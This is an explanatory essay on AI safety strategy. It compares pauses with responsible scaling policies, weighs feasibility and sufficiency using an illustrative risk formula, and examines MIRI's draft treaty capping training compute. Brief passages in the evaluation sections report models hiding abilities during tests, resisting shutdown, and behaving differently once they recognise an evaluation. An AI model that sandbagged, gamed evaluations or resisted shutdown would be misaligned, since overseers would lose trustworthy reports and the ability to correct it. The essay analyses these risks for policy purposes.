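# Is there a path to AI safety that is necessary, sufficient and feasible, and how would one look for it?

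## Where does the question come from?

Most proposals for preventing a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would either halt the training of more capable systems for a time or let it continue, provided that each developer has protective measures to match what its systems can do. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of an engineered pandemic, or AI systems that act against their developers' intentions and that nobody can shut down. A strong halt might well prevent such a catastrophe, but competing companies and governments would have to give up a great deal. Rules that developers write for themselves would require less of them, but may also prevent less. The question of whether any plan can avoid this trade-off and be necessary, sufficient and feasible goes back to a comment under a blog post in October 2023.

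In this debate, a pause means halting the training of more capable AI systems until some condition is met. Participants call this the resumption condition, and it might be a date, a set of safety rules or a scientific result. A stop has no planned end, and training would resume only if a broad consensus formed that it was safe to continue. People use the two words loosely, and part of the disagreement depends on which one a speaker means.

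A scaling policy is a developer's own set of rules for which protective measures it needs at each level of model capability. "Scaling" originally meant training models with more computing power and data, but in these policies it usually also covers better tools and prompting. The protective measures range from monitoring users to guarding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and many writers use "RSP" for any such policy. A scaling policy can require the developer to halt if a model turns out to be dangerous and the protections aren't ready, and to resume only when they are.

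### Two kinds of evaluation

A scaling policy depends on tests called evaluations. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, sorted them into two kinds in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a dangerous task if it tried, for example whether it could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. A safety evaluation tests whether, and when, a model would try to do something dangerous, such as talking people out of shutting it down. Hubinger at first called this an "alignment evaluation", and other researchers prefer "propensity evaluation". *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks*, a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, makes much the same distinction.

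Hubinger sketched how a rule might combine capability and safety evaluations. If capability evaluations, extrapolated to the next model, indicate that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the developer may train it. If it might be able to cause one, the developer runs safety evaluations and trains it only if they give confidence that it wouldn't try. Without that confidence, nobody trains anything larger. He offered this as an illustration and didn't claim it was a good scheme.

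In 2023 only the capability half looked workable. A model that only answers test questions can hide what it knows if it can tell it is being tested. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task being tested, makes hiding harder because the training corrects wrong answers whether or not they were deliberate. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewarded attempts, it could still hide an ability by never making a successful attempt, which leaves nothing to reward. Hubinger put more trust in fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. To defeat that, a model would have to predict and steer how training changes its own workings, which he thought unlikely until models were well past human ability.

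But fine-tuning only shows what a model can do once someone has trained it for the task. It reveals very little about what the model would do by default, which is what safety evaluators need to find out. Hubinger thought researchers would need to look inside the model and understand it to learn that, and nobody knew how to measure such understanding reliably.

### From the open letter to the first scaling policy

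The idea of a pause entered wide public debate with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The pause was to include all the key actors, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. Work on existing systems could continue. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's page now lists 31,810 signatures.

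The letter is less clear about when the pause should end than about when it should start. The sentence demanding the pause sets a minimum length of six months but no condition for resuming. Elsewhere, the letter calls for developers to build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which is a far harder test to meet than waiting six months. The labs didn't pause, and supporters and critics later read the demand both as a six-month pause and as a pause until that test was met.

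Anthropic published the first scaling policy on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A level 1 system, such as a program that only plays chess, poses no meaningful catastrophic risk. A level 2 system shows early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful in practice, and Anthropic placed its own models of the time at this level. A level 3 system substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy. Anthropic left level 4 and above undefined but promised to write the level 4 measures before it reached level 3. It acknowledged in the announcement that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" if capabilities advanced faster than the required safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability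 Scaling*, a statement for the British government's work on the subject, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The general idea came from ARC Evals, an evaluation group at the Alignment Research Center that has since become the organisation METR. Its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), followed a week after Anthropic's policy. On ARC's definition, a scaling policy specifies two things: the level of capability that a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on until the protections improve. ARC Evals wanted five components in a good one:

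- limits, meaning the observations that would show that further scaling is or might be unsafe;
- the protections that the developer needs in order to contain the risk;
- evaluation procedures that catch warning signs early;
- a response, including readiness to pause, if a model passes a limit and protections can't catch up quickly;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps to all this.

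METR's page gives the example of a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would need to be confident that no user could get that help from the model and that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If it weren't confident about users, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even inside the company. If it weren't confident about theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such capabilities until its security was good enough. For abilities that could lead to human extinction, the page says a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

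The same page includes an exception for developers. A company may in some scenarios continue scaling if it believes that its competitors' scaling is unacceptably dangerous and it has exhausted other remedies, such as lobbying for regulation. It should then openly tell its employees, its board and the state that what it is doing is no longer safe.

### The argument of October 2023

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, published on 14 October 2023, Hubinger disclosed that he had helped to draft Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP). He supported pausing and thought pause advocacy was building useful public support for regulation, but he complained that it asked for nothing specific enough to adopt. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition for resuming in mind, and suggested campaigning to have that condition written into scaling policies. Anyone without one wants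 a stop, and Hubinger sympathised but did not think a stop was yet realistic. He also laid out a route by which voluntary policies would turn into hard government regulation.

Many of the people who replied were unconvinced. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, the commenter aaguirre defended the open letter's pause as one that should last until someone affirmatively demonstrates safety to outside organisations. He argued that a single company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume that drove it to scale in the first place. Greg Colbourn found the charge of vagueness enraging and wrote, "Stop building bigger AIs! It's that simple." He thought that deciding whether and how to restart could wait. On the discussion site LessWrong, which hosted the longer thread, Joe Collman objected to the name "responsible scaling" because,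 like "responsible fishing", it implies that the activity will continue.

Hubinger had also written that developers can do capability evaluations "reliably and robustly" with enough careful engineering. David Krueger strongly disagreed, because new techniques for drawing abilities out of a model arrive unpredictably and a model with tools and other software around it can do more than the model alone. Hubinger conceded that his statement was probably too strong, but maintained that the problem was manageable, especially if developers restricted who could use their largest models. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a later review, lends Krueger some support, concluding that benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, often fail to establish the upper bound of what a model can do. However, Hubinger was defending tests that use fine-tuning, which are harder to fool than benchmarks.

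A commenter in the LessWrong thread guessed at what divided the two camps. In their view, advocates of a hard pause look for actions that are "necessary" and "sufficient" for safety, though these may be less "feasible" politically or in practice. Advocates of scaling policies describe actions that are "necessary" and more "feasible", but less likely to be "sufficient". The disagreement might then be about how feasible a pause is and how sufficient scaling policies are. The commenter knew of no path that met all three conditions, but was glad that people were exploring both approaches and their possible overlap, and hoped for more of this. They also wondered whether the friction was temporary, since both ideas were competing for the same attention while LessWrong's home page linked to pause protests in seven countries. The commenter disclosed a conflict of interest, which was that they supported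 the implementation of Anthropic's policy.

This was a guess about what other people were aiming at, and it fits some better than others. It fits Paul Christiano, who had done much of the thinking behind scaling policies, almost exactly. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he judged that even very good policies would leave some risk, and that a durable, enforced global pause that also covered hardware would reduce it further but be politically hard and very costly. The guess fits Hubinger less well. He called scaling policies "basically necessary as a first step", but the plan he built on them was meant to end in a regime sufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe, so he would not have agreed that he was giving up sufficiency.

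Not all the pause advocates accepted that they were giving up feasibility. One critic in the thread argued that the odds of a moratorium depend partly on what influential groups say about it, so each time they call it unrealistic, they make it slightly less likely. In a separate post, Connor Leahy and a co-author who signs as Gabe made a similar criticism of people who privately want AI progress to stop, conclude that this is infeasible, and then advocate only what they think they can get. Holden Karnofsky worried in *We're Not Ready* that advocating a pause might produce only a partial one, which exempted some countries or banned large training runs but not better algorithms and more hardware. He thought progress could then be extraordinarily fast once the pause ended. If he is right, a feasible pause may not be sufficient.

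The argument changed at least one document. ARC Evals had first described scaling policies as "one of the most promising paths forward", and that wording survives in *ARC Evals: Responsible Scaling Policies*, a link post of 28 September 2023. On 26 October, ARC Evals edited its page to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It explained in a footnote that readers had also worried that the original wording implied conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably.

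Both of the paths in the comment have changed in the three years since. The explainer *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* records that other developers have published scaling policies, but Anthropic has substantially revised the original. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, opens with recommendations for the whole industry, moves the safety levels to an appendix of notes, and adds another appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025, which has about 134,000 signatures, goes further than the six-month letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The tests have also become harder to trust. According to the press release *2026 International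 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. New proposals for an international deal include Plan A, which would keep scaling slowly under the deal, and Plan S, which would first halt scaling for several years.

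## What would a path have to satisfy, and can all three conditions hold at once?

In logic, a sufficient condition guarantees its result, and a necessary condition is one the result can't occur without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates this with an elephant called Nellie. If every elephant has a trunk, being an elephant is sufficient for Nellie to have one, and having a trunk is necessary for her to be an elephant. No plan for preventing an AI catastrophe is sufficient in this strict sense. Even under a worldwide halt, somebody might keep training models in secret, or an existing model might be more dangerous than anyone had thought.

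"Sufficient" is still useful in a weaker sense. A plan is sufficient if its residual risk is below a stated bar, where residual risk is the chance of catastrophe that remains if governments and companies adopt the plan and carry it out. The bar needs a time period, since a 3% risk over ten years is much worse than a 3% risk over a century. It also needs a list of the catastrophes it covers, because a plan might keep AI systems under control but do little about terrorists with engineered viruses. Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a plan is sufficient if one would accept a 5% risk and the other wouldn't accept 1%.

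It is easy to misjudge a path's residual risk by crediting the path with safety it wouldn't cause. The encyclopedia entry considers the sentence "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar." This could be true because Solange's contributions make any seminar good, or because she has a knack for picking good ones, in which case dragging her to a dull seminar won't improve it. Similarly, a world in which the United States and China had signed a strict pause would probably be more careful about AI in other ways too, so catastrophe would be less likely there even if the pause itself did very little. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause needs to know what the pause would do, leaving out the effects of any caution that would merely accompany it.

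### Feasible for whom, and by when?

In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith first roughly define a state of affairs as feasible if people could actually bring it about. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, explains that they then distinguish two senses of the term. In the first, a thing is either feasible or it isn't, and only hard constraints such as the laws of logic and physics can rule it out. In the second, feasibility comes in degrees, and soft constraints such as economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motivation lower it. People can sometimes overcome these soft constraints.

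The yes-or-no sense isn't much use for choosing between AI plans. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, states it formally: an outcome is feasible if some agent has an available action that gives the outcome a probability above zero. A ten-year global pause passes that test, and so does a pause that every AI company agrees to tomorrow morning. For politics she prefers the sense that comes in degrees, which she defines as the probability of the outcome given the best available action:

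feasibility of O = P(O | best available action)

On this definition, a long shot can be worth pursuing if the outcome would be good enough. Feasible also doesn't mean easy. Betting all one's money on black at a casino is easy, but the chance of doubling it is slightly less than half.

The probability depends heavily on who the agent is. Lawford-Smith's example is emigration from North Korea. Lifting the restrictions on leaving is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, because he only has to choose to. Taking in North Korean immigrants is not very feasible for Australia, because Kim would have to lift the restrictions first and he isn't going to. On her account, other people's unwillingness limits what an agent can achieve, but the agent's own unwillingness doesn't. So a protest group can reasonably say that a pause has a low chance because the government opposes it, but a head of government who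 says the same is only reporting their own decision. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky separated the two perspectives, writing that the world would pause now if it were all up to him, but that it isn't up to him.

Climate policy researchers have had the same trouble. Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, define feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions" and distinguish it from plausible and probable with the example of Anna, who might cross a lake. Her crossing is plausible if she gets a boat and learns to sail, feasible if she already has a boat and is learning, and probable if she has a boat she can sail and needs something from the other shore. They also note that researchers tend to treat their own audience's choices as free and everyone else's as constraints. Jenkins, in a study they discuss, assumed that American policymakers could set any carbon price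 but that opposition from businesses and households was fixed. He found that the highest price these groups would tolerate was about a hundredth of the social cost of carbon, the damage the emissions do, and concluded that the country also needed other climate policies. By the same logic, an adviser to legislators and an adviser to campaigners could give very different chances for the same AI pause without either being wrong.

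In *The Concept of Feasibility*, the philosopher Guillery goes further and argues that even the question of how feasible something is has no single answer, because it depends on which facts one holds fixed. Guillery imagines a small party that wants participatory democracy. If the party is deciding whether to try to assemble a parliamentary majority, it should probably hold fixed today's voters, parties and electoral system, and it will probably conclude that the goal is infeasible. If it is deciding whether to campaign to change public opinion, it makes little sense to hold public opinion fixed. Some of the 2023 argument about whether a moratorium was realistic looks like this. People who called it unrealistic were holding the politics of the day fixed, while the critic who replied that saying so lowers the odds of one was treating the politics as something to change.

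This is also why "infeasible now" differs from "infeasible". Someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it today, but can take a class and speak it in a few years. Lawford-Smith counts the lack of a language as a time-sensitive constraint. Similarly, if nobody today could check whether a foreign data centre was training a large model, a verified pause would be impossible this year but might be possible in 2030, and the sensible response would be to work on ways to check. A feasible outcome must also last. Lawford-Smith asks whether an action would produce the outcome in a more or less stable way, so a pause that governments abandoned within months would not count.

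For AI plans, feasible has to mean roughly that, given real effort by some named group, there is at least a stated chance that the relevant governments or companies adopt the plan by a stated date and keep to it. The weak point in this definition is "real effort". Guillery objects to defining feasibility by the chance of success if one tries, using the example of a person with a pathological fear of heights who could cross a chasm by walking along a plank. If trying means taking the steps, the crossing counts as feasible, even though this person could never make themselves do it. If trying means only setting out, anyone who would give up halfway makes their own goal infeasible by lacking resolve. The same problem arises with a government that might begin a pause and abandon it after six months for lack of resolve. Someone telling that government what it ought to do can reasonably ignore this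 possibility, but someone estimating the risk of catastrophe can't, because a pause stops protecting people once it ends, whatever the reason.

### What can be necessary?

A whole plan can be necessary only if nothing else would work. If two plans are each sufficient and governments could adopt either one without the other, neither is necessary. Taken literally, the hope in the 2023 comment for a necessary, sufficient and feasible path is a hope that exactly one workable path exists. It is hard to see why anyone would want that, since two workable paths would be better than one.

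It makes more sense to call a component of a plan necessary if every sufficient and feasible plan would contain it. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) worked out the logic of such components for causes. In his example, experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house wouldn't have caught fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short-circuit, the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have started the fire without the short-circuit. Mackie calls the short-circuit an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

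Many AI safety measures may have the same status. Suppose, for illustration, that only two combinations of measures would keep the risk below the bar. One consists of a halt to large training runs, limits on chip production, and verification, which means the parties can check on each other. The other consists of strict capability evaluations, very good security for model weights, and verification. Each combination would fail if any of its measures were removed. The halt is then an INUS condition, because its combination would fail without it but the other combination would work without a halt. Verification is necessary because it is in both combinations and, as Mackie points out, a factor found in every minimal sufficient condition is necessary.

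He adds that a part can be non-redundant and still be replaceable. If tamper-proof monitoring chips could do the work of human inspectors, then neither is necessary, although some means of verification is. So whether a measure counts as necessary can depend on how broadly one describes it, and people who disagree about inspections may still agree that some form of verification is needed.

Feasibility adds a complication that Mackie didn't face. A measure might be in every workable plan only because it wins support. For example, if a major government would never sign a treaty without an exemption for medical AI, that exemption is a necessary component, even if it does nothing to reduce the risk.

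This makes it hard to show that a measure is necessary without also judging the alternatives. Hubinger called scaling policies basically necessary as a first step, which is true only if no plan without them would both work and be adopted. An immediate, enforced global halt would be a counterexample if it were feasible. Hubinger could reply that the condition for lifting the halt would amount to a scaling policy, but that wouldn't persuade someone who wants a halt with no such condition.

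If no plan is both sufficient and feasible, every measure counts as necessary. "Every workable plan contains X" is then true whatever X is, because no workable plan leaves X out. A pause would count as necessary, as would a scaling policy or even painting the data centres green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar oddity in the textbook account of conditions, which treats "if p, then q" as false only when p is true and q is false, so a false p makes the whole statement true whatever q is. The first question to settle is therefore whether any plan is both sufficient and feasible, and anyone who says that a measure is necessary should be able to describe at least one plan that contains it and would work.

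A plan that meets all three conditions is logically possible but difficult in practice, because each added measure tends to lower the plan's residual risk but also to give somebody another reason to refuse it. If a plan needs three measures and each has an independent 50% chance of adoption, the whole plan has a 12.5% chance, though real measures are seldom independent. Silva discusses the philosopher David Wiens's argument that, because resources are finite, two goals can each be achievable alone but not together. Silva replies that one can assess each goal separately first and look at combinations later, and notes that some goals become more feasible alongside another. If a plan works only as a whole, the chance of adopting the whole plan is what matters, and it might even be higher than the chance of adopting some of the parts alone. For example, a government might accept limits on its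 own companies only in a package that includes verification that foreign companies face the same limits.

### Comparing a strong plan with a likely one

Someone who has to choose between plans needs more than a yes or no on each condition. Let a be the chance that the relevant parties adopt a plan and keep to it, r the plan's residual risk, and r0 the risk without it. Then:

overall risk = a × r + (1 − a) × r0

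The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk without any plan is 20%, the risk bar is 3%, and a plan counts as feasible if it has at least a 20% chance of happening. A pause would cut the risk to 2% but has a 5% chance. A scaling regime, meaning strict scaling policies with the force of law, would cut the risk to 12% and has a 50% chance.

| Plan | Residual risk (r) | Chance (a) | Sufficient? | Feasible? | Overall risk |
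|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2% | 5% | Yes | No | 19.1% |
| Scaling regime | 12% | 50% | No | Yes | 16% |

The sum is 19.1% for the pause (0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 20%) and 16% for the scaling regime (0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 20%). Neither plan meets both conditions, but the scaling regime is the better choice.

The formula can also be written as r0 − a × (r0 − r), which shows the trade-off between a plan's chance of happening and how much it would cut the risk. The pause would cut the risk by 18 percentage points, and the scaling regime would cut it by 8. A 50% chance of 8 points is worth 4 points, so campaigning for a pause is the better choice only if the pause's chance is greater than 4/18, or about 22%. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is and how well each plan would work should still back different campaigns if one gives the pause a 10% chance and the other gives it 30%. The threshold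 falls if the alternative is less likely to happen. If the scaling regime had only a 10% chance, it would be worth 0.8 points, and a pause with a 5% chance would be slightly better, at 0.9 points.

Changing the risk bar changes which plans count as sufficient, but not the risks themselves. At 3%, only the pause is sufficient. At 1%, neither plan is. At 15%, both are, and the scaling regime becomes a sufficient and feasible path, although the overall risk is still 16%. A person can therefore "find" a path just by tolerating more risk, so a claim to have found one means little unless we know the bar.

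Passing both bars doesn't make a plan the best choice either. If the pause's chance of adoption rose to 21%, it would be both sufficient and feasible, but the overall risk would be 16.2%, slightly higher than with the scaling regime. To bring the overall risk below 3%, the pause would need a chance of adoption above 94%. The risk bar applies to the world after a plan is adopted, and a campaigner doesn't know whether the plan will be adopted.

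Timing affects both a and r. Suppose five more years of campaigning would give the pause a 30% chance of being adopted, but with a 4% chance of catastrophe in the meantime. Its residual risk is then about 6%. The pause is now feasible but no longer sufficient, yet the overall risk, 15.8%, is slightly lower than with the scaling regime.

It is easy to combine an a and an r that belong to different plans. "A pause" can mean a strict global halt or one that exempts several countries, and each version has its own chance of adoption, a, and residual risk, r. An estimate that combines the weak version's a with the strict version's r describes neither. The same mistake is possible with scaling policies, if one combines the chance that companies will publish some policy with the safety of the best policy anyone has proposed. The comparison above also assumes that campaigning for one plan doesn't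 change the other's chances, which people on both sides would dispute.

Finally, a is the chance that the plan happens, and the campaign may account for only part of that chance. Guillery describes a good darts player with a brick wall between her and the board. A landslide might push a rock into the right place for her to stand on and throw, but that possibility doesn't make hitting the bullseye feasible for her. If most of the pause's 5% chance came from the possibility of a disaster that frightened governments into pausing, campaigners would be adding much less than 5%. They would be adding more if governments also needed a treaty ready to sign and the campaigners had written one.

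## What kind of pause would be enough?

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months. The most detailed draft treaty so far has no end date, and its drafters think the halt might need to last for decades. People call both a pause, but they would leave very different risks. A pause can fail because someone builds a dangerous system during the pause, or because it ends before anyone knows how to build such a system safely. How likely either failure is depends on which countries take part, whether hardware and algorithms stop improving too, and what has to happen before training resumes.

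### Strong and weak pauses

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, regulation would pause three kinds of work worldwide: general improvement of AI capabilities beyond the state of the art, construction of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and research on algorithms that could contribute significantly to more capable systems. People could still make AI better at particular tasks, such as search. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

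This pause would end once it was clear how to develop AI somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before the risk stopped being negligible. Karnofsky was describing a series of small steps with pauses between them. He thought the whole series could plausibly take decades, and he wasn't sure that even decades would be enough. Good enough information security might take years to build, and alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, needed scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule.

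He wanted to start in 2023 because he couldn't rule out that a slightly larger model would be catastrophically dangerous, or that better fine-tuning and tools would make an existing one so. If thieves spread a model's weights, people could make it more dangerous this way long after its developer lost control of it.

Karnofsky's pause is sufficient almost by definition, because under his condition for resuming, nobody takes a step until the risk is negligible. The remaining risk comes from misjudging a step, or from governments giving up on the pause too soon.

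Christiano's enforced global pause was similar, and would also have stopped the production of some types of computing hardware. He was much less sure about pausing only large training runs in the West while hardware production continued, and called the effect of this on catastrophic risk "more ambiguous". Development might move to countries with laxer rules, and once the pause ended, developers would have more hardware and could catch up faster.

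He also doubted that a pause would do much about some other dangers. He had elsewhere put a 15% chance on humanity messing things up in some other way during a period of rapid technological change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. He told a commenter who asked about this that a pause would help mainly by slowing technological change, and that he wasn't sure the world was becoming noticeably better prepared for these dangers over time.

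Karnofsky feared that progress might be faster after a partial pause. He also feared that the rules might have so many loopholes that they depended on people's honour, so that cautious people would leave AI development to the less cautious. But he thought an American law against training runs larger than the biggest of the day would probably be good if it had broad public support and was understood to last until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risk. He thought so even if enforcement was weak, there was no sign yet of foreign participation and the law didn't limit hardware or algorithms, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next party in power was likely to overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgement. Neither pause would limit hardware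 or algorithms, so they differ mainly in whether they would last and whether other countries might follow.

A ranking in the comments under Hubinger's post puts a strong pause first, good scaling policies second and a weak pause third. This fits what Karnofsky and Christiano feared, although Karnofsky's example of the American law suggests that some weak pauses might rank higher.

### MIRI's draft agreement

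*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write a moratorium as a treaty, and it borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has since produced a much fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The latest version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, July 2026) has the same title and keeps the same approach.

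The draft defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would have a veto over its decisions. The main limits are on how many arithmetic operations developers can use to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

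| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² operations | Only with approved techniques and the consent of US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10²² operations | Allowed without oversight |

DeepSeek-V3, which the authors considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could train a new model on that scale, but people could go on using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed the limit by mid-2025. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

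To enforce these limits, the coalition would monitor AI chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone could start a banned training run on unmonitored chips, but it would be impractically slow. Owners of monitored chips could still use them to run existing models, which is called inference.

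Factories could also continue to make AI chips as long as inspectors could track them. The coalition may cap annual production, but the draft doesn't require it to. In this respect, the agreement is weaker than the pauses Karnofsky and Christiano had in mind. The authors considered having governments decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. However, the authors thought monitoring could work and that the longer warning wasn't clearly worth losing the benefits of the chips.

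The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms can make models more capable even without more computation. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and put auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

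If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions and similar pressure, and could use sabotage and military strikes on data centres as a last resort. Members would promise not to retaliate against proportionate action of this kind. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still use force if it then pursued superintelligence.

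The paper's discussion suggests some conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field with a record of success over several years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The articles themselves leave these conditions out and give the agreement unlimited duration, so the draft is close to a stop rather than a pause, though the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can amend it by consensus.

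Scher and colleagues believe that their proposal would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today". They add that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Their claim doesn't mean that the residual risk would be low, because an agreement could hold off superintelligence for ten years and then collapse. They don't quantify that risk. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The case for the agreement doesn't depend on this, because Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

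The claim is also limited by the words "if implemented today". The draft mostly controls training because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If a model could do a large part of AI research itself, inspectors would also have to check what people were using it for. The authors expect these checks to be more invasive and don't know how hard they would be. The July 2026 version repeats the claim about "today" after eight more months of AI progress.

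### Rivals and stockpiled hardware

A pause that leaves out some developers gives them time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause, but with no enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for another developer to catch up. In either case, the world's leading developer would then be one that hadn't agreed to pause.

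If the leader pauses, a follower might take longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. There is less to learn as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind a paused leader would need more than six months to catch up. This makes a short one-sided pause look somewhat safer, but the follower still catches up eventually.

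Gan's model is less encouraging about a long agreement during which computing power keeps growing. If two countries halt and one later resumes training in secret, more computing power lets it get back to the level at which both stopped sooner, so the other has less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. Safety research that both sides match and verify extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. Different assumptions would give different numbers, but even the longest of these periods is under three years, and MIRI's draft might have to last for decades. A cap on chip production would delay the point at which cooperation breaks down by slowing the growth in computing power, which is a good argument for making the draft's optional cap compulsory.

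Stockpiled hardware is also a problem once a pause ends. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's supply of AI computing power doubles every year. If a pause banned only large training runs, that supply would be 32 times larger after five years. Developers could then jump to far larger models without first building and studying the sizes in between.

Karnofsky's ideal pause would protect against this by stopping factories from adding to the stock of relevant hardware and by having developers resume in small steps. The small steps would help even with a huge stockpile, because a rule that allowed only slightly more capable models each time would prevent a jump for as long as governments enforced it. The hardware objection is therefore strongest against a pause that ends on a fixed date or collapses.

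No treaty text can rule out a collapse, but some designs make one harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes agreements that rely on sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council from agreements in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. In the second kind, any signatory could halt AI development by withholding its key. MIRI's draft mentions a similar design, in which chips would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences, but its articles instead use less drastic ways to deter withdrawal.

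### Better algorithms

A limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of the yearly reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold.

The 16 chips that the draft would leave unmonitored would at first need two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 81 days after two years of progress, and in about nine days after four. If efficiency instead rose 60-fold each year, they would need only 12 days after a single year. The coalition could lower the limits to compensate, but its technical body can do so on its own authority for only thirty days.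 After that, either the United States or China could veto the change. Much smaller clusters would also be harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), detecting hidden computing capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold falls.

Progress might also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could make the coalition's limits far too high, with little warning.

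Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways:

- letting a model do more computation when it answers a question, which limits on training don't capture;
- distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one and needs much less computation to reach similar abilities;
- fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

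The last of these is a problem for the MIRI draft. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, 1% is 10²² operations, which is where monitoring begins, so most fine-tuning of such a model would need no approval. The draft's ban on very large amounts of further training wouldn't apply either.

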